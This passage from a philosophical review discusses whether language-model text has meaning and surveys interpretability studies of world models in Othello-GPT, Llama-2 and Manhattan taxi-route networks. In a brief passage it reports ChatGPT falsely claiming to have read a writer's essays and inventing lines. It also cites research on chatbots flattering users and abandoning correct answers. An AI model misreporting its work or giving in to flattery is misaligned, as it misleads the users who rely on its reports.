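Stone and Stojnić think neither the model nor anyone else needs an intention here. Suppose a friend plays the same game with Paul Barras in mind, another politician of the Revolution, but muddles the history and gives the facts of Robespierre's life. They hold that the friend's text is still about Robespierre. Many people would say that the friend has said false things about Barras. The model's description doesn't fit Robespierre perfectly. The best-known pamphlet for the third estate was by Emmanuel Sieyès, who outlived the Revolution by decades. So if the description determines the reference, it must do so by fitting Robespierre better than it fits anyone else.

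### Which bat?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models lack those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Suppose Sita says this because she sees a cricket bat in the window and mistakes it for the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and would naturally take her to be talking about it. On that reading, what she said would be true. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that it was false, because she meant the animal. If so, her intention determines which meaning "bat" has, even when every listener would choose the other one.

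The same happens with many other words. "Malik is quite tall" may be true of a five-year-old boy who is 130 cm tall, but only if the speaker is comparing him with other children his age. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in Britain and footwear in Canada. Since any string of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that words have no meaning without intentions. These intentions can be implicit. Sita doesn't have to think about the conventions of English, as long as her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat".

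They give several reasons why a model cannot have even implicit intentions of this kind. Before a model processes a text, a program breaks it into short pieces called tokens, which often aren't whole words, and gives each a number. The word "bat" gets the same number whichever kind of bat the writer meant. The model then learns to predict tokens, and the same kind of network could learn to predict sequences of amino acids or the brain activity of a fish. They argue that nothing in the model records that its numbers stand for words.

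The point about "bat" is true only of the first step. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains what happens next. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, represents each word by a list of numbers called a vector, and recalculates it from the words around it. In simplified form:

new vector for "bat" = (a₁ × v₁) + (a₂ × v₂) + (a₃ × v₃) + …

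Each *v* is the vector for a word in the passage, and each *a* is a weight that depends on how relevant that word is to "bat". A network has many layers of this kind, so "bat" ends up with one vector near "cave" and another near "cricket". Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that models distinguish word senses in this way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that two different vectors are no more about animals or cricket than one is. That may be right, but their objection would then be a version of the grounding problem rather than a point about ambiguity.

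Slips of the tongue are a problem for the claim that meaning requires intentions. In one of Stone and Stojnić's examples, a speaker intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by mistake. The sentence is false, and would be marked wrong in a quiz, even though the speaker never intended to talk about rats. In another, a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a text reminding the doctor's child about a test at four o'clock. A nurse who then tests a patient has misjudged what the doctor meant, but was right that the message had a meaning.

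Sita's case and the slip are compatible if intentions only help to choose among meanings that words already have. On that view, a model's sentence about a bat might sometimes be ambiguous, with nothing to settle which meaning it has, while "Madrid is the capital of Spain" would be definite. Stone and Stojnić go further and argue that rules of language mostly determine which meaning applies, even when people are speaking. They cite the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". Readers find it faulty, even if the speaker explains that "her" meant Thatcher, because the parallel structure makes "her" refer to Reagan.

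This is less convincing for sentences that make equally good sense on two readings. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example, "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses. Stone and Stojnić would say that the sentence has a different underlying structure on each reading, but something still has to determine which structure a given speaker used.

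### How meaningless text could be informative

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, people learn a great deal from text that means nothing. They explain this with what they call ersatz meaning. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. On their view, "bat" means nothing in the answer, but the user reads it as if a competent speaker of English had written it, and so takes it to be about the animal. The answer is relevant and informative only on that reading, and the belief the user forms from it is true.

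This explains how meaningless text could be useful, but it makes errors hard to describe. Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation, published by the writer Amanda Guinzburg in 2025, in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT praised the essays and claimed to be reading every word, but it had not retrieved them, and it attributed to her lines she had never written. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, we can't say that its statements were false, only that they would have been false if a person had made them.

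They also reject the comparison with a photocopier. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because the machine preserves what Carson wrote, whereas a model rearranges its material. They then imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same sentences as English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on texts in English* would end up with exactly the same settings and write the same things. They conclude that a model is sensitive only to the statistics of the text, not to whether it is intelligible.

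The argument seems to prove too much. A photocopier would also make the same copy of a book whether its language was English or English*, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful. Each copy has the meaning of its original. If derived meaning depends on where the words came from, we should expect identical models in the two communities to write identical sentences with different meanings. The case does show that nothing inside the model determines what its words are about, just as nothing in the colour game's program determined what "wabado" was about.

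### An octopus and a logician

Hattiangadi and Schoubye develop an argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who claimed in 2020 that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning". They used "form" for marks, sounds and other observable signs, and "meaning" for the relation between these and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* summarises Bender and Koller's best-known thought experiment. A hyper-intelligent octopus observes the messages between two stranded people until it can predict them, and then takes one person's place. It manages small talk, but it fails when a good reply depends on connecting the words with circumstances it has never been able to observe.

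This has held up poorly as a forecast of what machines would be able to do. Language models learn from far more text than two people could exchange, and they often give workable advice about situations that are new to them. But Bender and Koller's conclusion doesn't depend on the octopus being caught, because even an octopus that impersonated a person perfectly might have no idea what a coconut is.

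Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, separate whether a machine can learn what words refer to from whether its words refer, so the octopus could still send a message about coconuts. Their example is Luke, a student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which falsely credits him with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel proved that. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he is wrong about Peano rather than right about Gödel, even though the only thing he believes about "Peano" is true of Gödel alone.

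The name refers to Peano because Luke picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Most people cannot tell an elm from a beech, yet when they use either word it refers to the right tree, partly because they rely on experts. So referring to a thing doesn't require experience of it, or even true beliefs about it. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's lack of contact with the world doesn't by itself prevent its words from referring. Its training text consists of words with histories, and those histories bear on what the words refer to whether or not the model has any access to them.

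In their view, the question is whether a model belongs to the community that uses the name. They offer no decisive argument that it does, though models at least use language in ordinary ways. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that taking over a name also requires an intention. The philosopher Saul Kripke, whose work inspired this approach, held that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it for the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also worry about shared names. If a bank's chatbot tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score, the causal history of the name might lead back to a famous boxer rather than to the customer.

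The aardvark example shows that an intention can break the chain, but it doesn't follow that every link needs one. The runaway photocopier suggests that some links don't, since it has no intentions and belongs to no community. Names with more than one bearer are a harder problem, but the customer's own messages also help cause the chatbot's reply.

Luke's case is a difficulty for Stone and Stojnić, however. "Peano" in his message does not refer to whoever fits the description, whereas they think "Marion Starlight" does. They could answer that if a name has a history, the history determines what it refers to, and that only a brand-new name's reference depends on the facts that come with it.

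Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill answer the octopus argument differently, by denying that meaning requires a connection to anything outside language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, on their view, a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. People do not perceive justice, prime numbers or quarks directly either, and text contains a lot of information about how such concepts are related. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with the example of a logic gate. The rules for "and" fit any device with two states, so following them is not enough to mean "and". A whole language is much more tightly structured than one gate, so far fewer readings will fit it. But English* fits the same structure by definition, so relations between words can't rule it out.

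### Grounding through feedback

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière give more weight to the training in which people rate answers. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they argue that some language models, particularly those trained this way, have meanings of their own. They think a body or a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

Rhee (2026) proposes two conditions in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. A model's internal states must causally carry information about the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying it. Dretske and Millikan set the same conditions for animals. A model can meet the first through text, since what people write about Madrid depends on Madrid. Feedback can help it meet the second. If raters mark down the answer that Barcelona is Spain's capital, training changes the states that led to that answer, so the states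 that remain are there partly because they match the facts.

Lederman and Mahowald's objection about models without such training also applies here, but Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that some models can be grounded in limited domains without feedback, according to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023).

A more serious problem is that the feedback may not select for truth. Raters often prefer answers that agree with them, and Stone and Stojnić cite research showing that chatbots flatter users and abandon correct answers when challenged. A state that survives this training might have the function of tracking the truth, or of tracking what raters will approve. The two usually coincide on well-known facts, as flies and small, dark, moving things do around the frog's pond, so the theorists who disagree about the frog would disagree here as well.

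Even if the function is to track the truth, a defender of the replay view can point out that people gave the model that function by rating its answers. But raters judge only finished answers, as Thompson scored only whole circuits. They didn't choose any content that the states producing those answers may have.

Grindrod thinks Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the wrong kind of theory. They ask whether a model meets the conditions for having contentful mental states, and he finds it implausible that models are a source of such states. But a theory of how language gets its meaning may set different conditions, because speakers rely on a language system that already exists.

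Grindrod's main example is Millikan's theory of language. On this theory, a word or sentence form has a function, much as a beaver's splash does. A form that performs its function by corresponding to a state of affairs is about that state of affairs. Grindrod argues that a model relies on such a correspondence to produce its words, so the words have the intentionality that belongs to language. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* observes that even if this is right, it gives no reason to attribute mental states to the model.

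He also objects to classing such meaning as derivative. Lederman and Mahowald's definition of basic meaning rules out a system that uses words meaningfully in its own right without having beliefs or intentions. This is partly a dispute about labels. But on Oreffo's definition, the meaning of most model text looks derived, since the model's words are meaningful partly because people use them meaningfully. The same may be true of much that people say. For example, Luke's "Peano" depends on other people's use of the name as heavily as a model's does.

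Grindrod's other example is Gareth Evans's account of names, which allows models to use existing names but not to act as the "producers" who sustain a practice of using a name for somebody. This account fits "Peano" well but "Marion Starlight" badly, because there was no existing practice of using the second name that the model could join.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

Stone and Stojnić reduce the dispute to three claims. What chatbots write is meaningful. It can be meaningful only if chatbots have intentions to communicate. Chatbots have no such intentions. At least one of these has to be false, and the main positions differ over which:

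| Claim they reject | Who rejects it | What they then have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| The text is meaningful | Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Why it seems natural to call a chatbot's answer false |
| Meaning needs the producer's intentions | Stone and Stojnić, Grindrod | What decides between two readings that both make sense |
| Chatbots have no such intentions | Cappelen and Dever, in recent work | What an intention in a neural network would be |

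Cappelen and Dever now call their position "whole hog", because they credit ChatGPT with beliefs and desires as well as meaningful speech. Stone and Stojnić complain that they don't explore what a chatbot's communicative intentions would consist in. Lederman and Mahowald reject the second claim for most text, because the original authors' intentions are enough, and think "Marion Starlight" gives some reason to reject the third. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which language researchers were about evenly divided on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

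The second claim seems the weakest of the three. Photocopies, slips of the tongue and misdirected messages all count against it, and rejecting it doesn't require any view about what goes on inside a model. Other recent work is compatible with rejecting it. Keshet denies that models mean anything themselves but accepts that people can judge the text models write as correct or incorrect. Rhee argues that a model's reference is at best derivative, but stresses that a book has a human author whose meaning we can take for granted, whereas a model composes its answer on the spot. The model has to use the context to select Paris in France or Paris in Texas, which no book does. We therefore have to explain how it makes that selection, and researchers' findings about the inside of the networks are relevant to that explanation.

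If the second claim is false, a model's sentence can be wrong by the standards of its language, whatever the model's makers wanted. Even if OpenAI's engineers had privately decided that "Madrid" would stand for Lisbon, ChatGPT's answers containing the word "Madrid" would still have been about Madrid. The mistakes still matter mainly to people, such as Guinzburg, who might have sent an agent the wrong essays.

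Lederman and Mahowald assume for simplicity that people wrote all the training text, though they know some of it now comes from machines. *Technohybridism* (2026) asks what happens to a community's own meanings once model text re-enters its language. An ordinary word can keep its meaning as it passes through several models, as a copy of a copy can. But suppose history students picked up the name "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre from a model. If the name already referred to him when they picked it up, their use of it would derive from the model's.

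## Maps learned by models that were never shown one

A language model's words have their meanings at least partly because people already used them. Nobody had already used the numbers inside a network or agreed on what they would stand for. Yet some networks trained only on sequences, such as the moves of a game or the turns of a journey, develop internal states that match the layout of a board or a city, which no training example showed them. A match isn't enough to make a map, as Ellis's slab shows, so researchers also have to find out what the network does with these states.

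### Reading a network and changing it

As a network processes a sequence, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to estimate something from these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

estimated latitude = (w₁ × a₁) + (w₂ × a₂) + … + c

Each *a* is an activation, each *w* is a weight and *c* is a constant. The researchers adjust the probe's weights and constant to fit many examples with the correct latitudes, then test it on places they held back. The network being probed stays the same. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, which can pick up more complicated patterns.

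In an intervention, researchers change the activations partway through a calculation and let the network finish. Suppose they take the pattern that normally occurs at one street corner and replace it with the pattern for another. If the network uses the pattern to choose a turn, it should now choose one that suits the second corner.

### The Othello board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues used both methods on a network called Othello-GPT in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board, but the network received each game only as a list of the squares played. It started with no information about which squares were next to each other.

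Training on 20 million games of random legal moves reduced the share of the network's preferred moves that were illegal from 93% to 0.01%. The network had not simply memorised the games. Another copy, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on games it had never seen.

Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of the squares, only slightly better than probes of an untrained network. At the best layer, a nonlinear probe was wrong about 1.7%, compared with roughly 26% for the untrained network. This comparison matters because even an untrained network preserves some information about the moves, which a probe can use.

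To intervene, the researchers picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for it changed, for example from white to black. They had to repeat this in later layers because the network partly restored the original colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, the intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could produce the altered board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This second set is the best evidence that the network uses its record of the board, because it cannot have memorised moves for boards that never occurred in training.

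The linear probes had failed because the researchers were looking for the wrong code. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a linear probe works if it labels each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of "black", "white" or "empty". The network's code for a disc therefore changes every turn, even if the disc stays the same colour. As with the outputs of Thompson's circuit, nobody chose this code, and people had to discover it by studying the network.

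### Places in a language model

Unlike Othello-GPT, which was trained only on Othello games, Llama-2 is a family of general language models. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map in these models. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models and trained linear probes to estimate each place's latitude and longitude. For the largest model, the probe scored 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

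Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out a weakness in this evidence. A model might have a separate signal for each country but no information about where the countries are. The probe could learn in its own training to match each signal to that country's coordinates. It would then put each city near the middle of the right country, but the map would be in the probe, not the model. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with a whole country left out. The probes placed the missing country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong coordinates, which they considered weak evidence that the model had learned some geography.

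More recent work makes the weakness look serious. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis with fixed word vectors, which summarise which words tend to appear near which others. Although no network processed the place names, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.59, compared with about 0.87 for the smallest Llama-2 model. Most of Llama-2's advantage came from putting places in the right country. Someone who knew only each place's country and guessed that country's average location would score about 0.96. Within countries, Llama-2 ordered places better than the word vectors did, but still poorly.

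Barenholtz concludes that a successful probe can't show whether language models have a map, because words for currencies, languages and institutions already distinguish one country from another.

The same doubt applies to any probe. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that a probe could compute the Othello board from information that Othello-GPT carries but never uses. In the extreme case, a network might store only the list of moves, and a powerful enough probe could reconstruct the board by applying the rules to that list. The board would then be read by the experimenters, who trained the probe with the right answers, and not by the network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) compared probing with interventions on a network trained on a sentence-reasoning task. The interventions were far more selective, showing that only a few of the locations where probes found information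 affected the output in the expected way.

Some evidence suggests that language models use their map-like representations too. Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the value of a single unit in Llama-2 that tracked dates, and this changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), edits to the internal positions of objects changed the output as intended in all 100 tests for "above" but only 5 of 100 for "behind". A network may therefore use one part of what looks like a map and not another.

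### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on routes through Manhattan. Each training example contained a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-west". The researchers took the endpoints from real taxi rides, but computed the routes from a digital street map with 4,580 intersections. Some networks learned from shortest routes, others from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and others from routes that wandered at random.

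All the networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and a probe could usually identify the intersection the route had reached. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time.

Legal moves can be weak evidence of a map, however. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the board, but more than 99% of its moves are legal because the columns are rarely full. The researchers therefore added a harder test, which compares two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same ones. They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's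 turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest.

| Training routes | Intersection found by probe | Score for accepting the same continuations (1 is perfect) | Valid routes with 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes with 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 4% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 0.50 | 100% | 51% |

The researchers then tried to draw the street map implied by each network's routes. Their method added a false street only when a route could not fit the real ones. Even the map for the network trained on random routes was full of impossible streets, including some that ran east although they were labelled north-west and others that would have needed flyovers. Random errors could not explain this, because adding the same proportion of them to correct routes produced a map much closer to the real one.

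Vafa and colleagues also tested the Othello networks. The one trained on random games passed, but a version trained on championship games failed. Varied examples seem to help, perhaps because a network trained only on sensible play or efficient routes rarely has to keep track of unusual positions.

### A good map and a lost traveller

A walker with an accurate map can still go wrong by mistaking Church Street for Mill Street. If somebody reconstructed the map from the walker's route alone, it would look wrong. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) argues that the map reconstructed from the routes of the network trained on random routes looked wrong largely for this reason.

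The researchers found a pattern of activations for each intersection, and for 99.6% of intersections they could use it to identify the taxi's location correctly at least 90% of the time. Probes alone would not answer Vafa and colleagues, so they also tried "teleportation". They took a taxi one turn from its destination and replaced the pattern for its intersection with the pattern for another intersection that was also one turn from the destination, but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the turn that would have been correct from the second intersection. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it only 8% of the time when the researchers used the patterns of random intersections.

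The network also has a signal for the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed this signal, the taxi still made legal turns but often failed to reach distant destinations, so the map and the means of steering by it are different parts of the network.

The errors came mainly from overlap between the patterns. Each layer has only 1,600 activations, too few for each of the more than 4,500 intersections to have its own. The pattern for the true location is normally the strongest, but it weakens on long routes when the destination is still far away, a situation that hardly ever occurs in training. The pattern for another intersection can then become stronger, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but not at the true location. Often the turn is legal at both, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns.

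When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the pattern for the true location, the share of routes without illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In their version of the detour test, successful routes rose only from 63% to 72%, so losing track of the taxi's position may not explain every failure. Their defence also doesn't extend to the networks trained on shortest routes, where they could reliably identify only 13% to 17% of intersections by the same strict measure, and teleportation usually failed.

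The training method also affects how accurate the map is. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that when networks were trained to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn, the map reconstructed from them was closer to the real streets.

### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had found that its orbit was an ellipse. Newton explained the ellipse by a force. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns about the force. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which in Newton's theory depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

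F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

The network's predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to fit a formula to them, and it produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities.

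This is good evidence that the network did not rely on Newton's law when it learned a new task, but weaker evidence about what it used for the original task, since those predictions don't require forces. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trained networks on a simpler version of the problem. They added noise during training and entered positions as continuous numbers, whereas the earlier network had to learn which of 7,000 separate labels stood for neighbouring positions. Probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly from a network that could use the previous 100 positions, but when a network could use only the last two, probes read the force almost perfectly instead.

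Liu and colleagues conclude that the second network had become a Newtonian, but they tested this only with probes. Over a short time step, the acceleration is approximately:

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / (time step)²

A linear probe can do this sum itself. If the network kept the last two positions and predicted the next, the probe could calculate the horizontal and vertical parts of the force from them, even if the network never had. The probe's success with the overall strength of the force is harder to explain this way. Changing the supposed force inside the network would help settle whether the network uses it, because the predicted orbit should then bend accordingly.

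### Present, used, and there for a reason

These experiments bear on three different claims about a network trained on routes:

1. Information about the streets is present in its activations.
2. The network uses this information to choose turns.
3. The activations have the function of representing the streets.

A successful probe supports only the first claim. An intervention can support the second, as it did for Othello-GPT and for the network trained on random routes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats such results as enough to conclude that Othello-GPT's states represent the board. But the third claim is about what the states are supposed to do, not just what they do. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation, which depends on the states' function.

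Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, suggests looking for the function in the network's training. But training may reward a match with text rather than with the world. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but most people had not heard and still wrote "Warsaw". A model that answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland, but the first stage of training would still reward that answer, because it rewards only predicting what people write.

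The taxi network raises the same question. During training, the most likely next turn was always one a driver could take, so the two standards agreed. If the city later reversed a one-way street, the network's old turn would still be the most likely continuation of the routes it learned from, but a driver could no longer take it.

Millikan's method gives at least a partial answer. The later layers use the position pattern to choose a turn, and they could choose well in training only if the pattern matched the intersection the route had reached. A record of the legal turns alone would not have been enough, because the best turn also depends on where the destination is. The answer is less clear for other networks. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct Othello boards in a 2025 study, the reconstructed boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as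 the real boards. The states in those networks may have been about the available moves rather than the board.

The taxi network's routes came from a digital map, so if that map had put a bridge two blocks from its real location, the network would have learned the mistake. Its states would then match the map people had drawn but not Manhattan. A defender of the replay view can fairly say that people supplied the layout, although nobody decided how the network would store it or which pattern would stand for which corner.

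### How the network could be wrong

An impossible street in a reconstructed map is an error by the standard of whoever compares the map with Manhattan. To show that the network itself is wrong, we would need to find a state in it that normally matches a feature of the city, then show that the state doesn't match this time and that the mismatch causes the bad turn. We would also need a reason to say that the state was supposed to match. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a network treats two different inputs as the same, which helps explain its wrong answer.

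Beckmann and colleagues have most of this evidence about the taxi's position. In about a quarter of the illegal turns, the pattern for a wrong but partly similar intersection had become the strongest. Removing that pattern cut the probability of an illegal turn by about half. If training kept the position patterns because they matched the route's location, we can reasonably call these cases misrepresentation. Someone who doubts that this kind of training can give states a function will say only that the patterns failed to match.

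A network with an error about the streets themselves could have the taxi's position right and still be wrong about where a turn leads. To test for such errors, the researchers added the pattern for an intersection, gave the network a turn and checked which other pattern grew most. For 77% of streets, it was the pattern for the correct next intersection. The remaining streets may include real mistakes in the network's map, or the test may have been too crude. A better test would look for a street that, in the network's map, leads to the same wrong intersection whatever route the taxi has taken. Researchers could predict the illegal turns this error should cause, then correct the connection inside the network and see whether those turns disappeared.

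The network can recover from some mistakes about position without help, because it also uses its records of earlier locations on the route. It has no comparable way to correct its map. It receives only a list of turns, and although bad predictions changed its weights during training, they stay fixed afterwards, so an illegal turn on one route doesn't affect how it handles the next.
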